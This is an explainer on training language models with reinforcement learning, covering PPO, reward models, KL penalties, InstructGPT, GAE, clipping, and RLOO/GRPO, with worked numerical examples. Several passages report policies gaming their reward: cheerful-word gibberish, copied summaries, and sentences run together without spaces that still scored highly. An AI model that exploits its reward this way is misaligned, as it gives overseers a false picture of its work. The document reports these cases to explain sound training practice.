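# PPO, DQN and conservative Q-learning for training language models from reward signals

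## Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system makes a series of choices, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to earn more. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Those two stages need a correct next token at every position, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score for what the model wrote, which is often all that is available. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a mark for a final answer, a human judgement of a whole response and a pass or fail from software tests.

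Several families of methods can use such scores to improve a model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and its successors adjust the model's token probabilities directly, raising the probabilities of tokens that led to better results than usual. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate how much reward each possible next choice will bring, then take the choice with the highest estimate. Conservative Q-learning also estimates rewards, but it learns from a fixed set of recorded text and keeps its estimates low for choices that don't appear there. PPO came into large-scale use for language models in 2022 with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, and most later research has used similar methods. Yang and colleagues find that value-based learning has been little explored for language models. They suggest it as a possible research topic but don't claim that it will necessarily prove useful.

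### The token-level decision problem

All these methods assume a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. Han and Hu (2026) give a compact version for text in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Here, x is the prompt, y is the completion (the full text the model writes in answer), and y_t is the completion's token at position t.

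- The state s is the prompt together with the tokens written so far.
- The action a is the next token.
- The transition appends that token to the text, so the next state follows with certainty.
- The reward is zero at every step until the model emits a special end token. The completion then receives its score, r(x, y).

The language model is the policy π, which gives each possible next token a probability π(a | s). An episode is one run from the prompt to the end token. The probability of a whole completion, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

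When a language model writes a single answer to a single prompt, appending the same token to the same text always produces the same next state, so all the randomness lies in the sampling of tokens. A robot, by contrast, may end up somewhere different when it repeats an action from the same state. In a conversation, some of the tokens come from outside the model. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a collection of multi-turn test tasks, includes a car sale in which the policy writes the seller's lines and the environment supplies the buyer's, so the state at the seller's next turn also depends on the buyer's reply.

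Text generation is a difficult reinforcement learning problem because there are many possible choices and the reward comes late. According to Yang and colleagues, Llama 3, Meta's open model, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^500 different completions of 100 tokens. The reward is a single number given at the end, and working out which of the hundred choices deserve credit for it is called credit assignment.

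Textbook treatments add a discount factor γ, which shrinks rewards the later they arrive. Work on language models nearly always sets γ to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the 500th token would count for less than 1% of its full value at the first token. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sees no principled reason to discount within one answer, since the reward concerns the whole answer, but he says discounting may return for agents that take real steps such as running code. Yang and colleagues are more interested in discounting, as an easy and little-tried way to keep answers short.

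Developers cap the number of tokens in a completion, and a completion that hits the cap is cut off before its end token. A reward model scores these fragments unpredictably, so Lambert advises scoring only completions that finish and penalising the others.

One can also treat the entire completion as a single action in a one-step episode, a setup called a contextual bandit. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard practice mixes the two views. Developers fit the scorer to whole completions, as in a bandit, and then optimise against it token by token, with value estimates for partial texts. A method that treats the completion as one action gives every token the same credit, including those in a bad sentence of an otherwise good answer.

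### A two-token example

When a model writes only two tokens, the reinforcement learning problem is small enough to solve by hand. The first token is A or B, and the second, C or D, ends the episode. The reference model is a fixed model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. Training starts from it and later keeps the trained model close to it. In this example, the reference model writes A or B with probability 0.5 each. After A, it writes C or D with probability 0.5 each; after B, it writes C with probability 0.2 and D with probability 0.8.

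| Completion | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| AD | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| AE | 0 | 0 |
| BC | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| BD | 0.40 | 0 |

Token A has the higher expected reward, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, compared with 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 for B. But if the model picks the best second token, B is better, with a reward of 1.0 against 0.6 for A. Which first token is better therefore depends on how well the model chooses the second.

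Token E can follow A but earns no reward. It never occurs in the data, so its reference probability is 0. A network that estimates action values still outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that never appear in that position in the data. If its estimate for E is too high, no example in the data would correct it.

### Values, advantages and the critic

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard definitions. The state value V(s) is the reward to expect from the partial text s onward if the policy writes the rest. The action value Q(s, a) is the reward to expect after adding token a to s and then continuing with the policy. With no discounting and with certain transitions, the two are tied together by simple recursions:

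V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here s′ is the text s with a appended, r(s, a) is the reward at that step, and V is zero once the episode is over. The advantage is the difference between the two values:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point. In the example, under the reference policy, Q is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so the value at the start is 0.35 and the advantages are +0.15 and −0.15. After B, token C has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.2 = +0.8, and token D has an advantage of −0.2.

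These numbers belong to a particular policy and change when it does. Replacing the average over next tokens with a maximum gives the values for the best possible continuation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

Now A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 1.0. PPO uses values under the current policy, while Q-learning methods try to estimate Q*, and in this example the two rank the first tokens in opposite order. The disagreement may not last, because training that follows the advantages also makes C more likely after B, which raises B's value under the policy. If nothing changed after A, B's value would exceed A's once C followed B more than half the time. For this to happen, the model must keep writing B often enough to learn to follow it with C.

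Real models have far too many continuations to compute these averages, so the methods estimate them. Suppose the model writes BD and scores 0. A Monte Carlo estimate takes that 0 as a sample of the value of B. Such samples are right on average but noisy, since each one for B is either 0 or 1. Bootstrapping instead trains an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate. For token B, the target would be the network's current estimate of the value of the text "B", perhaps 0.3 when the true value is 0.2. This target is steadier and is available before the completion ends, but it passes on any error in the current estimate. A maximum in the target makes this problem worse, because it selects the estimates that are too high. If the network estimated the value of E at 1.5, the target for token A would also be 1.5.

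The critic is the network that estimates values during training. It can be a separate network or an extra output of the policy network. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an actor, which picks tokens, paired with a critic, which evaluates them. The critic's value estimates, V, are used to compute the temporal-difference error, r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), a one-step measure of a token's merit. When V is exact, this error equals the advantage. A critic for a language model requires substantial computing resources, and Lambert counts it as a fourth large network beside the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

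### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

Methods also differ in where the text they learn from comes from. On-policy methods learn only from text the current policy has just generated. Off-policy methods can also use text from another policy or from older versions of the current one, usually kept in a store that grows during training. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset and neither generate nor score new text during training. Levine and colleagues use the term behaviour policy for whatever produced the data, which may be a model, a group of people or an unknown mixture.

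Offline learning is attractive where new trials are slow, costly or dangerous; Levine and colleagues mention healthcare and teaching. Its weakness is coverage, the extent to which the dataset contains the choices that the trained policy would make. In the example, a thousand completions from the reference model would include about 250 each of AC and AD, 400 of BD and 100 of BC, the best one, but none of AE. A learner that overrated E but could write its own text would try it, score 0 and correct the estimate. An offline learner never gets that correction, which makes pessimism appealing. Pessimism, also called conservatism, means deliberately giving low estimates to choices that have little data.

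Large training runs are only approximately on-policy. Lambert explains that strictly alternating between generating text and updating the policy leaves processors idle while the longest completions finish, so developers run both at once and train on text from a slightly older policy. Han and Hu describe a subtler mismatch: the software that generates the text and the software that computes the updates can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. The usual correction weights each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. For a whole completion, that ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so a 1% discrepancy per token, always in the same direction, would compound to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens.

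### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The score r(x, y) may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No such program exists for helpfulness or tone, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a network learns to predict people's preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The fine-tuned model writes two completions for the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Developers then copy the fine-tuned model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train this reward model to give higher scores to the completions that labellers preferred.

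The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two completions have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Scores of 1.0 and 0.0 therefore imply a preference of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people actually made:

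loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

with y_w the winner and y_l the loser. With scores of 1.0 and 0.0, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scored completion and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other. Over many comparisons of one pair the loss is lowest when the gap in scores equals the log-odds of the observed preference, so a 73% majority pulls the scores about 1.0 apart and a 90% majority about 2.2.

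The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 101 and 100 imply a 73% chance that the first response is preferred, just as scores of 2 and 1 do. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This means a reward of 3 on one prompt is not comparable with a reward of 3 on another, unless something other than comparisons between responses to the same prompt fixes the level. Developers commonly shift the scores so that they average zero.

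Small gaps in reward are hard to learn. If the rewards in the two-token example were Bradley-Terry scores, labellers would prefer BC to BD 73% of the time but AC to AD only 55%. In a hundred comparisons of AC with AD, chance could easily reverse the majority. A policy trains against estimated scores and can exploit the errors in them.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

A policy that maximised expected reward and nothing else would, in the example, write BC every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it does not depend on a faulty reward. Even with perfect scores and perfect exploration, the optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring completion. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, π_ref:

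J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over completions sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses this objective for both human feedback and verifiable rewards, since they differ only in where r comes from.

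The problem has an exact solution, for which *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a short derivation. Attach a multiplier λ to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(y | x), and set the result to zero:

r(x, y) − β (log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all completions and makes the probabilities add up to one. A completion's probability under the best policy is thus proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

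At β = 0.5, the factors exp(reward/β) in the example are 3.32 for AC, 2.23 for AD, 7.39 for BC and 1 for BD. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.83, 0.56, 0.74 and 0.40, which sum to 2.53. Dividing each product by 2.53 gives the β = 0.5 column below.

| | Reference | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.044 |
| AD | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
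| BC | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.950 |
| BD | 0.40 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| Expected reward | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 0.23 | 2.04 |

At β = 0.5 the optimal policy still favors A as the first token, with a probability of 0.55, because making C follow B reliably would add more KL penalty than reward. The preference switches to B when β falls below about 0.34, and at 0.1 the policy starts with B about 95% of the time. β has the same units as the reward, so doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

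At the optimum, reward minus KL penalty is the same for every completion the policy can generate. If it were higher for one completion, shifting probability to that completion would raise the objective. At β = 0.1, BC has a reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.1 × log(0.950/0.10), or about 0.225. AC has a reward of 0.6 and a penalty of about −0.175, which is negative because AC is less likely under the policy than under the reference. Reward minus penalty is therefore about 0.775 for both.

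The probability of AE stays at zero whatever β is, because any probability on it would make the KL infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the best-rewarded completions among those to which the reference gives nonzero probability. Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a whole sequence can be so small that it is effectively zero.

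The logarithm in the KL term splits into a sum over tokens. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of his course on the subject, PPO implementations use this to penalize each token by β (log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s)), and they add the score at the last token. With the penalty, the learner therefore gets some signal at every step.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form of the solution to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because maximising reward without the penalty degrades the models, while some divergence-minimising methods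 that are not reinforcement learning work well. One can accept the algebra without accepting this conclusion. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in tasks like translation, although they think the spread of probabilities is still useful there as a measure of uncertainty.

A second reason for the penalty is that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. This reason is weaker when a program checks the answers, and Lambert notes that developers working with verifiable rewards often reduce the penalty or drop it, as DeepSeek did for its reasoning model R1. However, even a reliable checker does not prevent the language model from collapsing onto a few answers.

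Training is still necessary despite the exact formula for the best policy, because Z(x) has too many terms to compute in practice. It has four non-zero terms in the example, but more than 10^500 for a 100-token answer with Llama 3's vocabulary. Methods therefore work from samples or rearrange the formula so that Z(x) cancels.

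## PPO with a learned reward model: InstructGPT

OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2 with PPO and a learned reward model in 2019 and used much the same method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. InstructGPT is now obsolete, but many later methods use parts of its training procedure.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue fiction cheerfully or with vivid physical description, and to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the policy on the predicted reward minus a KL penalty. For the two fiction tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for labellers to prefer the trained model to the original in well over 80% of cases.

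Summarisation took 60,000 labels and went less well. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Even so, labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues called this worrisome. They suspected that labellers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. If so, PPO worked as intended, and the problem was what the labels measured.

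In the same experiments, a policy trained without the KL penalty produced ungrammatical strings of cheerful words, which a sentiment classifier scored highly. In another run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the researchers, who were asleep, didn't notice until training had finished. The model still wrote fluent text but was trained toward the lowest ratings. Because the instructions told labellers to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model's output soon became entirely sexually explicit.

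Runs with the same β often ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, so in some experiments the team adjusted β automatically. After each batch, a controller raised β if the KL divergence was above a target and lowered it if it was below, by at most 2% at a time. The team also compared PPO with the exact optimum, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, which they could estimate by sampling for a small model and a known reward. After two million episodes PPO was still well short of this optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

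### InstructGPT's data and reward model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to the wide range of requests customers sent to OpenAI's models. They trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by | What labellers supplied |
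|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | customers and labellers | example answers |
| Reward model | 33,000 | customers and labellers | rankings of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,000 | customers | nothing |

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight of them. Training on all the comparisons for a prompt together prevented the overfitting and saved computation.

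Policies of all three sizes used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter one could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute. In a test that held out one group of labellers at a time, reward models predicted the preferences of the groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was probably little room to improve accuracy on such data.

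### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

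The gains in these comparisons come from supervised fine-tuning as well as PPO. InstructGPT had a 73.4% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which is a better measure of what the later stages added.

On tasks that should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also often hedged. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions, which encouraged labellers to reward humility, led the reward model to score hedging too highly.

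PPO also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data, with eight such examples for every PPO episode. Raising β instead greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the scores on the two tests they tried. The published version of InstructGPT includes the next-token training.

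### Deriving the policy gradient

To improve the policy, one needs to know how the expected reward changes with the network's parameters. For one prompt, let R(x, y) be the total reward of a completion, meaning its score minus its KL charges. The expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all completions, and its gradient is

∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns it into an average over completions that the policy itself writes:

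∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

An average can be estimated from samples. R also depends on the parameters through the KL penalty, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.

The logarithm of a completion's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the formula splits into one term per token, each weighted by R. These weights are noisy. If every completion scored between 9 and 10, each update would try to raise the probability of everything the policy had written, and only the small differences would carry information. Subtracting a baseline b(s), which may depend on the text so far but not on the next token, removes this problem without changing the average:

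Σ_a π(a | s) b(s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The natural baseline is the state value V(s). A token also can't affect rewards that came before it, so those drop out as well, and what remains is the advantage:

∇J = E[Σ_t Adv(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t)]

Each update thus raises the probability of tokens that did better than the policy's average choice and lowers the probability of the rest. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) reports that weighting by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. This result requires the true advantages, which a real system has to estimate.

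### One round of PPO

With a learned reward model, one round of training goes as follows. The numbers are InstructGPT's.

1. The policy writes a completion for each of 512 prompts, and the software records the probability it gave to every token.
2. The reward model gives each completion a score.
3. The software charges every token its share of the KL penalty, with β = 0.02, and adds the score to the reward of the last token.
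4. The critic estimates the value of the text at every position, and the software combines these estimates with the rewards to get an advantage for every token.
5. The optimiser splits the batch into eight parts of 64 completions and takes one gradient step on each. The policy learns from the advantages, while the critic learns to predict the rewards that actually followed.
6. The software discards the completions, and the updated policy writes new ones.

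InstructGPT's training ran for 256,000 episodes, or 500 rounds and about 4,000 gradient steps. Each prompt appeared about eight times, with a new completion each time.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Step 4 has to choose between a Monte Carlo estimate, which is noisy, and a bootstrapped one, which inherits the critic's mistakes. Generalised advantage estimation blends the two. It starts from the temporal-difference error at each token,

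δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and adds up the errors from the current token onward, shrinking each by a further factor of λ:

Adv_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total later reward minus V(s_t).

The two-token example shows this trade-off. Without the KL penalty and with an exact critic, the temporal-difference errors equal the true advantages: −0.15 for B, followed by +0.8 for C or −0.2 for D. The last column of the table shows the effect of a critic that values the text "B" too highly, at 0.5.

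| λ | Advantage of B, from BC | Advantage of B, from BD | Average, exact critic | Average, critic overrates B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| 0.95 | +0.61 | −0.34 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| 1 | +0.65 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Setting λ = 0 is ideal when the critic is exact, because every sample gives the correct estimate. With the faulty critic, the estimate at λ = 0 has the wrong sign, and more samples would not help. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise for this reason. At λ = 0.95 most of the error disappears, but the estimates are almost as noisy as at λ = 1.

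The compromise changes in longer texts because, at λ = 0.95, an error 50 tokens later keeps about 8% of its weight and one 200 tokens later keeps almost none. The final score therefore affects the training of early tokens in a long answer mainly through the critic, and an inaccurate critic does more harm there than in this example.

### Why PPO clips the probability ratio

Generating text is expensive, so developers want several gradient steps from each batch. After the first step, however, the completions come from a policy that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

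ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. At the start of a round every ratio is 1, and the gradient of ρ_t Adv_t equals the policy gradient. As training continues on the same batch, nothing in this objective tells the optimiser to stop. A token that did well in one sample would earn more and more credit as its probability rose, although the evidence for it would still be one sample. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore cap the credit:

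L = E[min(ρ_t Adv_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Adv_t)]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range.

The example uses λ = 1 and ε = 0.2, and the old policy writes B with probability 0.5. A sample of BC gives B an advantage of +0.65, so the objective grows with the probability of B until that probability reaches 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2. Above 0.6, the term stays at 0.78 and its gradient is zero, so the sample stops pushing the probability up. A sample of BD gives B an advantage of −0.35 and stops pushing the probability down at 0.4.

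Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose other samples have lowered the probability of B to 0.35, a ratio of 0.7. For the BC sample, the unclipped term is 0.455 and the clipped term is 0.52. The minimum is the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the probability of B back up. The clipped term has zero gradient here, so with clipping alone this sample would not change the probability of B.

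Clipping stops a sample from pushing its probability ratio further outside the allowed range, but other samples in the batch can still do so because every token's probability depends on the same network parameters. The range is proportional to the token's old probability, so it is narrow in absolute terms for rare tokens. For example, if a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.01, its sample stops pushing that probability up at 0.012.

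Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping gave 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with 0.2 and 0.70 with 0.3. Penalizing the KL divergence from the previous policy instead gave 0.74 at best. InstructGPT also used ε = 0.2, although the networks in the robot tests had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

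Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch. Because that version is updated every round, the policy could stay within the limit each time and still drift a long way over 500 rounds. The KL penalty discourages this drift by penalizing distance from the reference model, which stays fixed.

### How B falls and recovers

A fifth of the samples that start with B continue with C and give B an advantage of +0.65, while the rest continue with D and give −0.35. B's average advantage is −0.15, so the first update lowers the probability of B on average, even though the best completion starts with B. A small batch with unusually many BC samples could raise it instead.

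The same samples also make C more likely after B. If the policy follows the exact gradient in small steps, with separate parameters for each choice and no KL penalty, B's probability falls from 0.50 to about 0.33. By then C follows B about 53% of the time, the value of B equals that of A, and B's probability starts to rise again.

Halving B's probability also halves the rate at which the policy learns about C. A few large early steps could make B so rare that the policy hardly ever samples BC and gets a reward for it, which is a strong reason to keep each round's changes small.

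### Memory and computing costs

PPO keeps four networks in memory. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the reference model and the reward model stay fixed.

For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and the reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the critic and reward model had 6 billion each. At two bytes per parameter, the four models take up about 724 gigabytes, not counting gradients and optimiser state. For the smallest policy, by contrast, the critic and reward model were each more than four times the policy's size.

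Sharing parameters between networks would save memory, but Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to combine the reward model with the policy and failed. They had at most 60,000 labelled examples for the reward model and two million episodes for the policy. Keeping the reward model accurate took so many passes over the labelled examples that it overfit.

The other main burden is the need for fresh samples. Even with clipping, a batch is useful for only a few gradient steps, because the ratios drift away from 1 and more and more samples stop contributing to the gradient. InstructGPT made one pass over each batch, while Ziegler and colleagues made four. A method that learns from stored text does not need fresh samples.

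The PPO stage, though, used less than 2% as much computation as pre-training. For the largest InstructGPT model, PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10^15 operations per second.

### Implementation details and stability

The published equations leave out much of what a working system needs. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 system for summarising Reddit posts, using open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds, for a million episodes each, and listed over 20 details that they considered relevant. They tested only one of the PPO-specific details by training with and without it, and justified the others by reasoning or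 earlier work.

The best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. At 1 billion parameters, two runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, which at β = 0.05 means penalties of roughly 2.5 and 4.3, but still ended with a higher total reward than the others. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. A developer who watched only the reward would have chosen these runs.

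A weak reward model may be part of the explanation. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the largest agreed on 77%.

The reward model is trained only on its output at the end-of-text token, and its outputs at other tokens are nearly always negative. Huang and colleagues therefore give unfinished completions a fixed reward of −1 instead of the reward model's score. They also warn against using the end-of-text token to pad examples to equal length. Training software ignores padding, so the language model would never learn to stop.

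The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, as it did in InstructGPT. If its outputs were random instead, the advantages would be meaningless at first and the early updates could damage the policy. The copy is far from perfect, because the critic has to score partial texts and the reward model was trained to score only finished ones. Still, it already represents labellers' preferences, and training turns it into something close to a token-by-token reward model.

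PPO training has to run without dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token different probabilities on two passes. The probability ratios then differ from 1 before any training has happened, and the KL penalties become unreliable. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues listed incompatibility with dropout as a drawback of an earlier method that PPO was meant to replace.

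Advantage whitening subtracts the batch average from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. In the example, with λ = 1, the first-token advantages average 0 and have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so +0.65 becomes about +2.0 and −0.35 becomes about −1.1. After whitening, the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

Huang and colleagues did test whitening the rewards themselves. It made summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often, but at equal lengths PPO did about equally well with and without it. PPO's summaries were also generally longer than those of the supervised models, and its win rate rose with length, either because longer summaries were better or because GPT-3.5 favours them. PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning at every length, so length accounts for only part of its lead.

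### What remained in use in 2025 and 2026

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it was widely known that OpenAI had used a variant of PPO, and Lambert says many early efforts elsewhere built on that. The basic cycle of writing, scoring and updating is still used. So are probability ratios and clipping, including in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became especially popular for training models to reason.

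Critics have become less common because GRPO and several other methods estimate the baseline from other completions to the same prompt. This removes a large network, the problem of initialising it, and generalised advantage estimation. These methods generally give every token in a completion the same advantage. When GRPO includes a KL penalty, the penalty is usually a separate term in the loss instead of being subtracted from each token's reward.

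Researchers were still revising PPO's clipped objective in 2026. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing it with one that has no clipping. Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters less than the training data.

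## Policy gradients without a critic: RLOO and GRPO

PPO trains a critic to supply the baseline in the policy gradient. In February 2024, researchers at Cohere and at DeepSeek each published a method that gets the baseline with less compute, from the rewards of several completions for the same prompt.

### The argument against the critic

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO solves a problem that rarely arises in fine-tuning. In games and robotics, training usually starts from a random policy, and unbiased gradient estimates can be too noisy to learn from. A critic reduces the noise but adds some bias. A language model is already a good policy after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. It puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so very large, destructive updates are unlikely and there is little benefit in accepting bias to reduce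 noise.

They tested this by varying λ in PPO's advantage estimates. Reward was highest at λ = 1, which relies least on the critic's predictions, and fell steadily as λ decreased to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off slightly improved the results. The policy changed so little between generating a batch and training on it that clipping was rarely needed.

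Ahmadian and colleagues also treat the whole completion as one action, because the score comes only at the end. They use REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992 that weights the gradient of log π(y | x) by R(x, y) − b, the total reward minus a baseline. The simplest baseline is a running average of all rewards during training. This average ignores differences between prompts, so a poor answer to an easy prompt can score above it while a good answer to a hard prompt scores below it.

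### Leave-one-out and group-normalised advantages

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) corrects for the difficulty of the prompt. The policy writes k completions for each prompt, and the baseline for each completion is the average reward of the others:

Adv_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

The baseline doesn't depend on the completion it applies to, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

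Adv_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the policy in the two-token example generates each of the four possible completions once. Without KL penalties, the group's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.36.

| Completion | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.6 | 0.47 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.28 |
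| AD | 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| BC | 1.0 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +1.39 |
| BD | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −1.39 |

The group average includes the completion's own reward, which technically biases the estimate. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that this is harmless because it only multiplies every RLOO advantage by (k − 1)/k. With k = 4 samples the factor is 0.75, which a slightly higher learning rate would cancel. Dividing by the standard deviation has a more important effect.

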